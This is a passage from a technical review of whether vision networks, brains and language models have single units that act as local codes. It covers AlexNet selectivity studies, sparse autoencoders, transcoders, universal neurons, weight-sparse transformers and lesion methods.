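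The unit counts as a butterfly detector by the 0.75 cut-off, but a threshold set just below its 60 strongest images finds only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs. Lowering the threshold finds more butterflies but also admits more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 per cent of the images above the threshold with the best informedness are false alarms. They conclude that calling this unit a butterfly detector is a mistake, and that AlexNet and similar networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

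The high false-alarm figure depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are. In their methods, Gale and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the share of non-Monarch images that exceed the threshold, but in their results they use the share of images above the threshold that are not Monarchs. These two numbers can be very different because Monarchs make up only 0.17 per cent of the photographs.

The rate defined in the methods can be no higher than about 12 per cent for unit 1199. Informedness equals recall minus that rate, and recall cannot exceed 94 per cent, because 72 of the Monarchs (5.8 per cent) do not activate the unit at all. To reach an informedness of 0.82, the unit must therefore keep at least 88 per cent of other images below the threshold. (The same figures imply that at most 98.7 per cent of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs, so "more than 99 per cent" appears to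 be slightly too high.)

We can compare three hypothetical units that each respond to 95 per cent of Monarch images but also respond to 5, 1 and 0.1 per cent of other images, respectively.

| Other images above the threshold | False alarms among all images above it | The same share if half the photographs were Monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 5% |
| 1% | 86% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 38% | 0.1% |

Most people would call a unit in the second row a good butterfly detector, yet 86 per cent of its detections would be wrong. The lowest share of false alarms that Gale and colleagues found for any unit was 96 per cent, about what the unit in the first row would produce. That figure alone does not show that AlexNet's units are poor at telling butterflies from other things.

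These units are not good enough to do AlexNet's job alone. The network has to choose among 1,000 classes, so about 999 in every 1,000 pictures are something other than a Monarch. Because Monarchs are so rare in this task, a unit that identified them by itself would have to reject nearly all the other pictures. Le's face unit had a much easier test, in which a third of the pictures were faces.

The 72 silent cases are better evidence against a local code, because they don't depend on how common Monarchs are. AlexNet classified all 72 pictures correctly while unit 1199 was inactive, so it must have recognised those butterflies using other units. A single mislabelled photograph among 720,000 could ruin a unit's score for recall at perfect precision, so Gale and colleagues also measured recall at 95 per cent precision, which tolerates a few such errors. They found a similar pattern.

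### Units for what?

A more serious limitation is that the survey looked only for units that match ImageNet's own classes. ImageNet gives each of many dog breeds its own label. A unit that responded to every dog and nothing else would be a perfect local code for dogs, but no single breed would dominate the images that activated it most, so it would have low precision and fail the strict criterion for every breed. Its informedness could still be high, because most of ImageNet's classes are not dogs, but the survey would attribute that score to a single breed and miss the local code for dogs. Approximate versions of such units may exist. In the object network that Zhou and colleagues studied, 23 of the 256 units in the last convolutional stage detected dogs or parts of dogs. The null result therefore applies only to ImageNet's 1,000 classes and leaves open whether AlexNet has local codes for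 broader or narrower categories.

Gale and colleagues partly addressed this by testing units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, and by pooling ImageNet's three classes of bus. They examined 49 such units in three newer networks, using 100,000 photographs, of which 300 showed buses. The best unit had 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, which is nearly 200 times the number expected by chance but short of the 0.75 cut-off. In one network, the unit with the highest Network Dissection score had no buses among its top 100. Some of the apparent errors could be street scenes that contain a bus but carry another label, though this is unlikely to explain why that unit's top 100 included no labelled buses. The unit was evidently responding to a feature that often overlaps with buses in Network Dissection's pictures but is more pronounced in other ImageNet objects.

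They also tested whether people can tell what a unit detects by looking at computer-generated images. For each unit, a program generated 100 realistic images that strongly activated it, and 333 volunteers judged whether a panel of such images had an object, animal or place in common. Five or six people saw each panel.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of those, share whose agreed object matched the most activating photograph |
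|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Few hidden units produced recognisable objects, and when they did, the object usually differed from the one in the photograph that excited the unit most. For one unit in conv5, people agreed that they saw dogs. The photograph that excited it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean selectivity was computer monitors. Different measures can therefore give different preferred objects for the same unit.

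The output layer can be used to check this method because each of its units is trained to stand for one class. About 40 per cent of these units did not produce images that people reliably recognised as an object, so the method misses many units whose function is already known, and it probably misses some in the hidden layers too. The instructions also told people to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit with a clear preference for stripes would have counted as uninterpretable. Even allowing generously for both problems, the gap between 59 per cent and 3 or 4 per cent is large.

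### A prediction that failed

Based on the 2018 simulations, Gale, Martin and Bowers expected most local codes in deep image networks to lie between the early layers and the last hidden layer. A shortage in fc7, AlexNet's last hidden layer, was therefore consistent with their prediction. But conv5 and fc6, where local codes should have been more common, had none for any of the 1,000 classes.

Sampling can't explain this, because if the three layers had contained even ten local units, the chance of missing all of them would have been below 1 in 2,000. The survey left out the earlier convolutional layers, but units there are unlikely to represent whole objects. Zhou and colleagues found that a unit in the fourth convolutional layer responds to a region only about 60 pixels across.

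Gale and colleagues suggest that AlexNet lacks local codes because it identifies one image at a time, so the superposition catastrophe never arises. This explanation fits the short-term memory networks that Bowers's group had studied, but not the 2018 simulations, in which networks learned local codes while classifying one pattern at a time. Gale and colleagues also acknowledge reports of very selective units in image-generating networks, where the catastrophe doesn't arise either.

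The block of digits that each class shared in 2018 better explains the local codes, since they disappeared as this short-cut became less reliable. Photographs of Monarchs have no such reliable feature in common. The butterfly can be large or small, open or closed, and on any background, so a network may not extract anything common to all Monarchs until the output layer. Martin found further support for this account. Making the members of a class systematically less alike lowered the selectivity of hidden units, and making them more alike raised it.

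The strict criterion is also much harder to meet in AlexNet. In the 2018 study, a unit had to separate 50 patterns from 450 others. A Monarch unit in AlexNet has to separate 1,241 photographs from 720,295 others, and a single exception disqualifies it. The two studies could therefore give opposite results even if their units were equally selective by a more lenient measure. Running the 2020 measures on the 2018 networks would show how much of the difference comes from the criterion. The failed prediction matters less to the general argument that local codes deserve attention than its having been tested. But it does undermine the idea that results from the small 2018 networks carry over to larger ones trained on natural images.

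### Interpretable units in newer vision models

Researchers have since focused on whether people can understand a unit, which is a weaker requirement than a local code. In one widely used test, people see nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that barely excite it, then choose which of two new images also excites it strongly. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reviews a study that applied this test to 720 units and other features from nine vision models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more interpretable. The test shows whether the images that most excite a unit have something visible in common, and unit 1199 would almost certainly pass it.

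Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, automated the test and used it to compare single units with directions, which are weighted combinations of units. They worked with a network trained on small photographs and found directions by grouping similar patterns of activation. They scored each unit or direction by how alike the five images that activated it most strongly looked, and directions scored as more interpretable than units. The advantage was greatest for simple properties such as colour and smaller for object categories. They analysed an early layer, where their automatic measure agreed best with human judgements, so the result doesn't show that directions are better at the level where one would expect a unit for dogs. They report that their conclusions largely held in three datasets of recordings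 from visual neurons.

Results like this have moved much of the field from single units to features, which may be spread over many units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this shift to individual units so often responding to unrelated things. Even researchers who still describe single units tend to use more than one concept per unit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a large human evaluation of five methods for describing units in vision networks, in which the clear winner represented each unit as a weighted sum of several concepts.

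Evidence also suggests that a minority of units becomes more selective as models grow. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* examines "Rosetta neurons", units whose activations closely match those of a unit in an independently trained model. The researchers gave 50,000 generated images to pairs of vision models, ranging from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, and looked for units that were each other's best match. The number of matching units grew as a power of the total number of units, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many units would have about four times as many matching ones, so their share would fall by 60 per cent. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

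The researchers then showed GPT-5.4, an AI model, the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly and asked whether they reflected a single visual feature. The proportion of units that passed rose with scale among the matching units and fell among the rest. This could partly reconcile the two sides, since larger models would have both more clearly interpretable units and more units that no one can interpret. But the evidence of selectivity again comes only from the images that activated each unit most strongly. These units' recall, and whether any comes closer to the strict criterion than AlexNet's best unit did, would be much more informative.

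The number of local units in a network can also depend on how someone chooses to arrange it. *DUNE* (2026) describes a way to split a unit that responds to several things into more specialised units. The method traces which units in the previous layer drive each kind of response, and gives each new unit a share of the original weights. The new units' activations add up to exactly the original activation, so the network's output stays the same. Two networks can therefore give identical answers to every picture while one has more local units than the other, so the task alone does not determine the number.

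### Do brains and vision networks share units?

If the tuning of single units were an accident of training, there would be no reason for two networks to develop the same units, or for either to match a brain. Most comparisons between networks and brains cannot test this. They measure whether two systems treat the same images as similar, or whether a weighted combination of many units can predict a neuron's response, and neither result depends on how any single unit in the network is tuned.

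These comparisons have other limits. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that the best vision models predicted activity in almost every visual region at least as well as another person's brain did, so the scores no longer separate good models from one another. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models predict neurons far better than neurons predict models. A network may therefore contain everything needed to predict a brain and still represent much that the brain does not.

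In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) paired each unit in one system with the most closely correlated unit in another and checked the match on new stimuli. They then rotated the first system's code, which replaced every unit with a mixture of units but left the distances between patterns unchanged. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) later applied this method to language in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

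Suppose two networks each have one unit for faces and one for places, and the two units vary independently and by the same amount. Each unit has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other network. Rotating one network's code by 45 degrees produces a unit for "faces plus places" and another for "faces minus places". The other network's face unit now has a correlation of at most 0.71 with either of these units, although any measure based on distances would be unchanged. If real networks matched as well after a random rotation as before, their individual units would be arbitrary.

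Khosla and colleagues found that the preferences of single units were consistent between individual brains, between networks with different designs and goals, and between brains and networks that handle the same kind of input, such as images. They also found that the original units had practical advantages over rotated ones, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to the next stage. These findings weaken Plaut and McClelland's view that similarities between patterns matter more than what individual units do. They also give some empirical support to the theorems of Whittington, Dorrell and their colleagues, who had predicted that limits on energy use would favour particular units.

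De Varda and colleagues note that existing units come much closer to the best possible match in vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They leave the reason open, but suggest that a language model may have to use the same hidden units for many aspects of language at once. Citing work by Daniel Yamins and Aran Nayebi, they explain that independently trained networks develop similar units because hard tasks have few good solutions. Networks trained on such tasks therefore tend to converge, and this extends to single units when each unit passes its input through its own non-linear function. Such units evidently do not depend on biological importance, since *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that networks develop units selective for categories such as faces and food without any information about how much these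 matter to people.

A unit-level comparison of AlexNet with the brain can reveal differences that weighted combinations of its units do not show. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) compared AlexNet with the three main pathways of the human visual system beyond its early stages. The ventral pathway is the one most closely associated with recognising objects. Weighted combinations of AlexNet's units predicted brain activity about as well in the ventral pathway (a correlation of 0.18) as in the lateral one (0.18), and slightly better in the dorsal one (0.23). A measure sensitive to individual components showed a much closer match with the ventral pathway than with the other two. The main components in the ventral pathway were selective for faces, places, bodies, text and food.

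Shared units are not necessarily local codes, because a unit could recur in every network and every brain and still respond to several unrelated things. De Varda and colleagues make the same distinction. The components in the visual pathways come from brain scans, in which each measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons, so they can't show that any one neuron is selective for food.

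Recordings closer to the level of single neurons suggest graded responses instead of detectors. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found that activity in 41 per cent of responsive recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the temporal lobe, and 44 per cent in the right one varied steadily along some axis, which for one channel ran from natural to artificial objects. The researchers built these axes from combinations of a network's features, so a neuron that follows one need not have a counterpart among the network's units. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* similarly found that many neurons in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, respond in proportion to an image's position between the kind that excites them most and the kind that excites them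 least. Such a neuron has a describable meaning, like a unit that tracks size, but its activity alone would not reveal which object is present.

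## Single units in language models

Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text. A program can easily check many of the properties that help them predict it, such as whether a passage is in quotation marks, whether a noun is plural or which letter a word begins with. Researchers can therefore test a unit on millions of examples, although some of the best-known reports relied on far fewer.

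### Quotation marks, sentiment and grammatical number

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained long short-term memory networks to predict the next character of either *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one unit. One unit switched on inside quotation marks. Another had a high value at the start of each line that fell until the line ended. The training procedure could not link an error to anything more than 100 characters back, yet the quotation unit tracked a passage of about 230 characters. It had therefore learned something more general than the patterns it trained on.

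But the evidence consists of a few passages of text coloured by the unit's activation. Karpathy and colleagues did not report how often the unit was wrong, or what share of units behaved like this. According to *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017), such plots rarely support definite or quantitative conclusions, and they become less useful as networks grow.

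Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a classifier to tell positive from negative reviews, with a penalty for using many units, and found that it relied mostly on a single "sentiment unit". On film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at 1 or −1, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

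Radford and colleagues inferred that this unit holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment, but they did not report how well the other 4,095 units performed without it. Those units might have done nearly as well, so the inference doesn't follow. The unit's activation was also on the wrong side of the threshold for 7.7 per cent of the reviews, so it fails the strict local criterion.

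In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) switched off each of a network's 1,300 hidden units in turn. They tested whether the network still chose the right verb in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the noun nearest the verb differs in number from the subject. Without unit 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular second noun fell from 92 to 48 per cent. Without unit 988, accuracy on sentences with a singular subject and a plural second noun fell from 87 to 54 per cent. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. No other unit consistently had such a large effect.

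In the easiest sentences, such as "the boy most probably greets the guy", removing any one unit made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to read the subject's number from all the units except the two. It worked at first, but after the second noun it gave that noun's number instead. The network thus had a local code for carrying number over long distances and a distributed code for short ones. Lakretz and colleagues call the two units grandmother cells and cite Bowers, although a unit for "plural" represents a property shared by thousands of nouns rather than one familiar thing.

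Later work on agreement has mostly looked at larger groups of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selects the 1 per cent of units whose activations differ most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Because the researchers set that share in advance, the method can't show whether one or two units would have been enough.

### A unit whose meaning depends on the dataset

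Most language models are now transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks with one hidden layer that process each token separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the residual stream. People use "neuron" for an MLP's hidden units and sometimes for single numbers in the residual stream, but the two are quite different.

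In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, a transformer from Google, about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten sentences from each source that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags or pockets. Anyone who had used only one source would have given the unit a clear but wrong meaning.

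Unit 221 was typical. Pairs of annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most activated 25 randomly chosen units, but in only 14 per cent of randomly drawn sets. Units averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Annotators also found patterns 82 per cent of the time for random directions, which mix all the units together, so individual units looked no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures.

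Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's activation space. Sentences from each source occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be similar, even if the direction means nothing.

They also divided the sentences from each source into five groups by a unit's activation, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. It did in all four sources for 1.9 per cent of unit-word pairs. If the groups were in random order, this would happen for fewer than one in ten million pairs. So some units do track something across sources, but the sentences that activate them most are a poor guide to what it is.

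These results are weaker evidence against local codes than they seem, because the "neurons" were positions in the residual stream after the last layer. Unlike the hidden units of an MLP, these positions do not each pass their input through their own non-linear function, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to have a meaning.

MLP units have also been hard to explain. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe the units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 saw the texts that most activated a unit and described what they had in common, and the researchers scored the description by how well it predicted the unit's activations on other text (*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, 2024). *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether the units were active for all the texts that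 fitted their descriptions and for no others, which is close to the strict local criterion. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates. But a bad description doesn't prove that a unit has no single meaning, since GPT-4 may have missed it.

*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) computes the input that would most activate a unit and compares it with real words, instead of describing the unit in writing. In general, words could not express what a single unit encoded. This is evidence against units that encode particular words, but weaker evidence against units that encode grammar or topic.

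Researchers now often check units on several kinds of text, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) concerns units that promote one particular next token, and argues that these may escape the illusion because their role depends less on context. The texts that most activated them came from at least two different collections. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines units that supposedly signal when a model is making something up. It confirms that such units help to detect false answers, but no single unit was predictive on all three sets of questions. A few units did keep their role across datasets and in both models tested. (The models are close relatives, since MedGemma is a medical version of Gemma 3.)

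### Sparse autoencoders

By the early 2020s, most units in transformers seemed to be polysemantic, and the usual explanation was feature superposition. Researchers therefore began to look for directions instead of units, mainly with sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the standard definition. In outline, the method works like this:

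1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point in the network.
2. Train a second network, the autoencoder, to reproduce those activations from its own hidden layer, which is much wider. Arora and colleagues used autoencoders with eight times as many units as the recorded list had numbers.
3. During training, penalise or limit activity in that hidden layer, so that only a few of its units are active for any token.
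4. Collect the texts that activate each of the autoencoder's units, and describe what they share.

Each unit in the autoencoder corresponds to a direction in the language model, and researchers call it a feature. Suppose the language model has two units, with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, and the autoencoder has three units, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the activations by the components of each direction and adding the products gives 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If only one autoencoder unit can be active, the third is active because its value is the largest. Multiplying its direction by 1.0 reproduces the original activations exactly, so one active unit in the autoencoder represents two active units in the language model.

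A feature found by a sparse autoencoder can be local in the autoencoder but distributed in the language model. It is local in the autoencoder if its unit represents only one thing. In the language model, it is a pattern over many units, each of which takes part in other patterns, so it is distributed by the 1986 definition. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a philosophical discussion, likewise describes features as complex patterns of many units active together.

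A direction does not count as a local code just because a unit in the next layer can read it with a single weighted sum, since even the plainest distributed codes can be read this way. In the dense code for four items, the dog was 1100, the cat 1010, the cup 0101 and the key 0011. Adding units 1 and 2 gives 2 for the dog, 1 for the cat and the cup, and 0 for the key, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the dog. Similar sums pick out the other three. Treating every readable direction as a local code would therefore make this textbook example of a distributed code local for all four items.

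When several features are active at once, they can interfere with one another if they share units, but not if each has its own.

### Doubts about features

A feature that looks meaningful may also reveal little about the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some of their own parts frozen at random values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several measures. High scores can therefore reflect patterns in the text, or the scoring method, more than anything the language model has learned.

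Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, nearly duplicate single MLP units. They counted a feature as a match if its input weights and its output weights each had a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the unit's (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In thirteen published transcoders for open models, matching features were rare in early layers but often accounted for around half of all feature activity in late ones. In the late layers of Google's Gemma models, their share rose from 58 per cent in the smallest model to 83 per cent in the largest.

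They then trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer and compared the features from separate training runs.

| Features in the transcoder | Recur in another run | Match a unit | Both | Share of feature activity from features that match a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 25.0% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 20.2% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 16.3% |
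| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 19.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 12.8% |

About 90 per cent of the features that match a unit recur in another run. Of the features that match no unit, about 9 per cent recur in the smallest transcoder and 1 per cent in the largest. More than half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder match no unit, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's conclusion that only features that match units recur is too strong. The last column also shows that the share of activity depends heavily on how the transcoder is built. But a feature that disappears when training starts from different random numbers is hard to regard as part of the language model.

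The finding makes single units worth studying again, but it does not show that they are local. A unit is typically active three times as often as its matching feature. The strongest activations of units were about as easy to interpret as those of features, but when Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled the whole range of activations, units were noticeably harder to interpret than features. The units' weaker activations fell into several groups, each with its own theme. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in their small models, where a unit had one main feature and several minor ones.

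Many modern MLP units can have negative as well as positive activations, and different inputs produce each sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each unit as two features. Such a unit could represent two things without ambiguity, because the sign of its activation shows which one is present.

In their test with pairs of adjacent words, they looked for the unit that best separated texts with the pair from texts without it, for each of 1,500 common pairs. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.988, close to the maximum of 1. Yet the text that activated the chosen unit most almost never contained the pair, whereas the best transcoder feature passed this check 75.6 per cent of the time. The two results are compatible because an area of 0.988 means that, on average, 1.2 per cent of the texts without the pair activate the unit more than a text with the pair does. Most texts lack any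 given pair, so in a large collection this would amount to thousands of texts. In a Gemma model that divides its MLPs into many specialised parts, and so has far more units, the best unit passed the check for 20.1 per cent of pairs.

### Units that recur across models

An older way to find meaningful units is to look for those that separately trained models share. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting weights. For each MLP unit, they found the unit in each other version whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other version's units. They called a unit universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

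In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The share was also 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M, but 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer such units, and point out that Bills and colleagues found fewer units with good descriptions in larger language models. But Pythia-160M is about the same size as the small GPT-2, so size can't be the whole explanation.

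Most of these units had a clear interpretation. The most common kind was active almost exactly when the current token was a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, to the token's position in the text, to plurals, or to places in Canada or Japan. For 18 of the 26 letters, a unit responded most strongly to the letter by itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. These letter units resemble the letter detectors in the short-term memory networks, although nobody had trained the language models to recall letters.

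These results all came from ordinary training, but the 1 to 5 per cent is the share of units that recur across models, not the share that are interpretable, since an interpretable unit could exist in only one model. Gurnee and colleagues also found many near-duplicate units within a single model. They suggest that some of these may respond to the same common feature while each also responds to different rare ones, which correlation over ordinary text would hardly register.

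*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows such units through training. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80 per cent of them were still universal at later stages. They are therefore not just an artefact of when training stopped.

### Two hundred units for one verb

Arora and colleagues asked how many units an ordinary model uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sentences that required one or the other and ranked its MLP units by their estimated influence on the choice. They then left the highest-ranked units unchanged and held the rest at their average values. About 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, roughly as few as the number of autoencoder features needed.

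Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because they used MLP outputs, which are mixtures of the hidden units. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden units themselves, they needed about a hundredth as many hidden units as MLP outputs. This supports the distinction between hidden units and positions in the residual stream, and suggests that researchers gave up on single units partly because they had often examined the wrong ones.

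But 200 units for one grammatical distinction are still a distributed code, and far more than the two that Lakretz and colleagues found to be critical. (The two studies used different tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They identified 257 influential units and hand-picked 23 (9 per cent) whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, to illustrate the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The 9 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the share of units that can be interpreted. One unit in the "Dallas" group responded mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responded to words ending in "un". If their descriptions are right, both units help the model with this question, but neither is a local code for the thing its group is named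 after.

### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to change training so that units become easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each unit then has so few connections that the model has little room to spread a concept over many units. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

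Researchers searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do each of 20 simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than the corresponding parts of ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One MLP unit was active for both single and double marks, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer used the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

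This account of a quotation unit is much better than the one Karpathy and colleagues gave ten years earlier by colouring text, because it explains what the network does with the unit's activation. However, Gao and colleagues chose the circuits they studied in detail because they looked simple, and they do not report what share of all units is interpretable. When they checked units on the full range of training text, some but not all had exactly one meaning. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

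Some units were easy to understand but not strictly local. One part of the network had three distinct values, for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a list within a list. The middle value identifies its category but fails the strict criterion, as does the middle band of the connective unit in Berkeley's logic network.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a test of 100 randomly chosen units in a model trained with a limit on how many units can be active at once. For each unit, an AI model described the texts that activated the unit most, then used the description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the unit and ten that did not. On average, it sorted 86.6 per cent of the texts correctly, 43 per cent better than for a comparable ordinary model. The ordinary model's score must therefore have been about 61 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.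 However, the test was more likely to include texts that activated a unit strongly, so it may have missed much of what the weaker activations meant.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of units. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where this most changed the model's predictions, and had an AI model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They tested the rule by restoring the weight only where it applied. A rule counted as good if this undid at least 75 per cent of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid no more than 25 per cent. They excluded rules that applied to more than half of all tokens.

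| Model | Training | Rule works on the text used to write it | Rule works on new text | Rule works reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' code model | sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Story model | sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Story model | ordinary | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | ordinary | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design, so the difference between them is good evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to interpret. The table also shows the size of the interpretability illusion. In Pythia-70M, 12 per cent of the weights seemed to have a simple role, but only one in thirty of those roles remained reliable on other text. Any share of interpretable units estimated from a single sample of text may be inflated in the same way.

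Local codes in a network trained to be sparse are real, but they result partly from the experimenter's choices, as word units do in the interactive activation model. They show little about how often ordinary training produces local codes. Sparse networks are also unlikely to replace ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for the same ability.

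### Units for people and places

The nearest thing to a grandmother cell in an ordinary language model comes from Yona and colleagues. They took 200 well-known people, cities and countries and wrote several prompts about each one, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". For every MLP unit, they measured how far its activation at the end of the name rose above or fell below its usual level, in standard deviations, and calculated

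score = (average deviation)<sup>2</sup> / (spread of the deviations across prompts).

The score rises with a unit's consistency as well as its strength. A unit that averages 10 with a spread of 2 scores 50, while one that averages 5 with a spread of 0.25 scores 100. The highest-scoring unit became the candidate for each person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99 per cent of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers, although the search covered every layer.

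Evidence suggests that the candidate units do more than detect a string of letters, although Gurnee and colleagues found that units for particular words are also concentrated in early layers. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same unit, and Yona and colleagues found similar stability for the acronym FBI and for the name of Paris in several languages. In this respect the units resemble the human neuron that responded to both Halle Berry's face and her written name.

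A high score doesn't show that a unit is selective for one person. Yona and colleagues defined the usual level with 399 generic prompts that were not about any particular person or place, so a unit that responded equally to every American president would score high for Obama, and the method would pick it out as Obama's unit. The search also produces a top-scoring unit for every name, whether or not the model has a dedicated one. To find out how specific the units were, Yona and colleagues had to suppress them and check which facts the model could no longer recall.

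## Removing and stimulating single units

Yona and colleagues report that suppressing one of these units can remove a language model's recall of a single person or place. Recordings alone could not have shown this, because a unit that doesn't affect the output can show the same activity as one that does. Thomas and French illustrate this problem with a lamp.

### What a lesion can show

Ablation, or lesioning, means switching a unit off. In an artificial network, researchers usually fix the unit's activation at zero, present the same inputs again and count the new errors. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. They also warn that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably do drastic damage.

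A lesion that causes no errors does not prove that the unit is unused, because the network may have a spare copy of it, like the second detector for the letter I in the short-term memory network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, suggest that this problem explains some of the conflicting results in the field. They cite a study by Rana Ali Amjad and two colleagues in which selective units seemed unimportant when removed one at a time but useful when removed in groups.

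Removing a unit doesn't prove that it stands for one thing, either. Take the dense code for four items again (dog 1100, cat 1010, cup 0101, key 0011), with an output unit that recognises the dog when units 1 and 2 add up to more than 1.5. Without unit 1, the sum for the dog is only 1, so the network no longer recognises dogs. It no longer recognises cats either, but a researcher who tested only dogs, cups and keys would see a loss confined to dogs and might call unit 1 a dog detector. The remaining three units still have a different pattern for each item, so the information survives, but the network fails because its output connections still rely on unit 1.

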